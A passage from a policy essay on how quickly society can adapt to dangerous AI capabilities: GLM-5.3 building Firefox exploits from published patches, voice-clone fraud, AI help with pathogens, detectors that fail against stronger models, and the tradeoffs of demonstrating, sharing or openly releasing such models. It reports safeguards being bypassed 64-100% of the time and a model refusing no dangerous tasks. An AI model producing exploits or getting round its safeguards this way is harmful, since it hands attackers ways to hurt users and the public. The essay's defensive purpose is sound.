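Even here, the update channel can fail. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and work out how to attack the flaws. It produced working exploits for six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user could have lost saved passwords and files just by opening a malicious web page.

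The experiment demonstrated a capability, but it worked much like a bug report. Mozilla was an obvious recipient and could respond by shipping fixes sooner or publishing the code later. The experiment may have given attackers an idea, but Silvanovich had already concluded that AI models could work out a flaw from its patch, so the likely gain for defenders seems larger than the gain for attackers.

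Voice imitation has been widely publicised, but the response has been mediocre. In early 2024, more than four years after the fake chief executive's telephone call, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call on which all the other participants, apparently senior colleagues, were fake. We can't tell from one theft how many companies had improved their procedures by then. But a simple solution existed, since anyone asked for a large payment can hang up and ring back on a number they already have. The difficulty was getting every employee with access to money to do this under pressure from someone who sounded like the boss.

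A central organisation can sometimes make the change for everyone. A bank that lets customers use their voice as a password can turn that off for all of them in a day. In March 2024 OpenAI described a system that could imitate someone's voice from a 15-second recording, and urged banks to phase out voice passwords. It did not release the system widely. Other companies already sold voice-cloning tools, so attackers learned little from the announcement, while banks got a specific recommendation they could act on.

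AI help with designing pathogens is the hardest case. The attackers who would gain most have some scientific training but lack an expert's judgment. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. As in the disputes over publishing bird flu and horsepox research, a warning is easier to justify than a method.

Toner suggests preparing for the danger by checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing medicines that work against many viruses. A developer can give a warning without revealing the method by testing whether its model helps novices, publishing the overall result, and keeping the questions and answers private. Toner points to one such warning from OpenAI, which said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She argues that the adaptation buffer for that danger has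 already begun.

That buffer may also be short. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The model refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks it received. A few months is enough time to change an ordering rule at a DNA supplier, but not to build a vaccine factory.

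### Does a defence against a weak model stop a stronger one?

An early demonstration of a capability usually shows a weak version of it. The demonstration helps later only if the defences people build still work when the capability improves.

Grover's detector for AI-written articles is an example of a defence that did not hold up well. When Grover's creators used it to remove the articles it could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Suppose a detector catches nine fake articles in ten. An attacker with a copy can write ten, discard the nine it catches, and publish the tenth. The detector then stops none of the articles that reach readers, even though the detector itself has not changed.

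This detector relied on signs that the writer was a machine, and better models leave fewer of them. Advice to listen for a robotic tone on the phone has the same weakness. The advice may even do harm later, if people conclude that a voice without that tone must be real.

Calling back on a known number is a much better defense against improved voice imitations, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. It would stop even a perfect imitation unless the attacker also controlled the telephone line. Similarly, memory-safe languages prevent a whole class of mistakes no matter how clever the person looking for them is, and a good respirator filters particles whether or not the virus they carry is new. A list of known dangerous genetic sequences is less reliable, because a new design may not be on it.

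A weak demonstration can also make people underestimate how quickly the danger will grow. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose that a model must complete every step, and that it has the same independent chance of success at each one. The whole attack then succeeds this often:

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
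|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model completes each step of a long attack 90% of the time, the whole attack nearly always fails, and an observer might reasonably put the problem off. Raising that rate to 99% makes the attack succeed most of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step, but GLM-5.2 did something similar in AISI's test. It kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, though its successor may get past that point.

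The same arithmetic can help defenders. If a company adds one more barrier that any attacker has only a 10% chance of passing, the strongest attacker in the table succeeds about 7% of the time instead of 72%. The benefit shrinks if better models are also better at passing the barrier, so it has to be one that greater skill doesn't help with, such as a separate device that must approve each login.

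Early demonstrations are most useful when they lead people to defences that don't depend on attackers' current mistakes. GPT-2 was not very useful in this way, because it prompted work on detecting machine-written text, a kind of defence that better models undermine.

Defenders may also be able to use each new model to protect society from attacks by its predecessors. Toner has heard people argue this, and thinks it can work to some extent in some cases. A five-month lead helps a company that can use a new model on its own code within days, but is not much use to one that takes a year to buy new security software.

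### Demonstration, access and release

A developer can demonstrate a capability without letting anybody use it, which gives defenders a reason to prepare and attackers at most a hint. That hint sometimes helps attackers a lot, as with the PHP flaws, but it matters less if they already expect the capability to exist. The demonstration should also include enough evidence for outsiders to check it, or people may dismiss it as marketing, as Schneier did with part of Anthropic's account of Glasswing.

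Giving selected defenders access helps more, because they can find and repair their own weaknesses. In August 2026, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to chosen security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA reported that Z.ai delayed the public release by about two weeks to check security and strengthen the model's safeguards. Two weeks would have been enough for the partners to use the model to test their most important systems, but not for most organisations to repair the weaknesses they found.

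Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender and gets access, and volunteers and small companies are easy to leave out. The more people the developer includes, the harder it is to keep the model from spreading. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

Releasing the model to everyone reaches the defenders who weren't on any list. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its data to an outside company. Running one is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But attackers get the lower price too, and nobody can recall the copies they have made. Safeguards do little to stop them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques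 to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, argued in October 2026 that the danger was smaller than many people had feared. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm, so he thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. A run of serious disclosures followed, including the PHP flaws, and people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that an attacker using the Firefox flaw would still need people to visit a malicious website.

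Neither the quiet month nor the noisy one settles the question, because victims may take months to notice a break-in, and the PHP attack came from researchers working with an OpenAI model, not from criminals using GLM-5.3. Lambert's comparison also leaves out what defenders did between April and August. They had about five months with stronger models before GLM-5.3 came out, and they would not have had that lead time if Mythos had been released openly in April.
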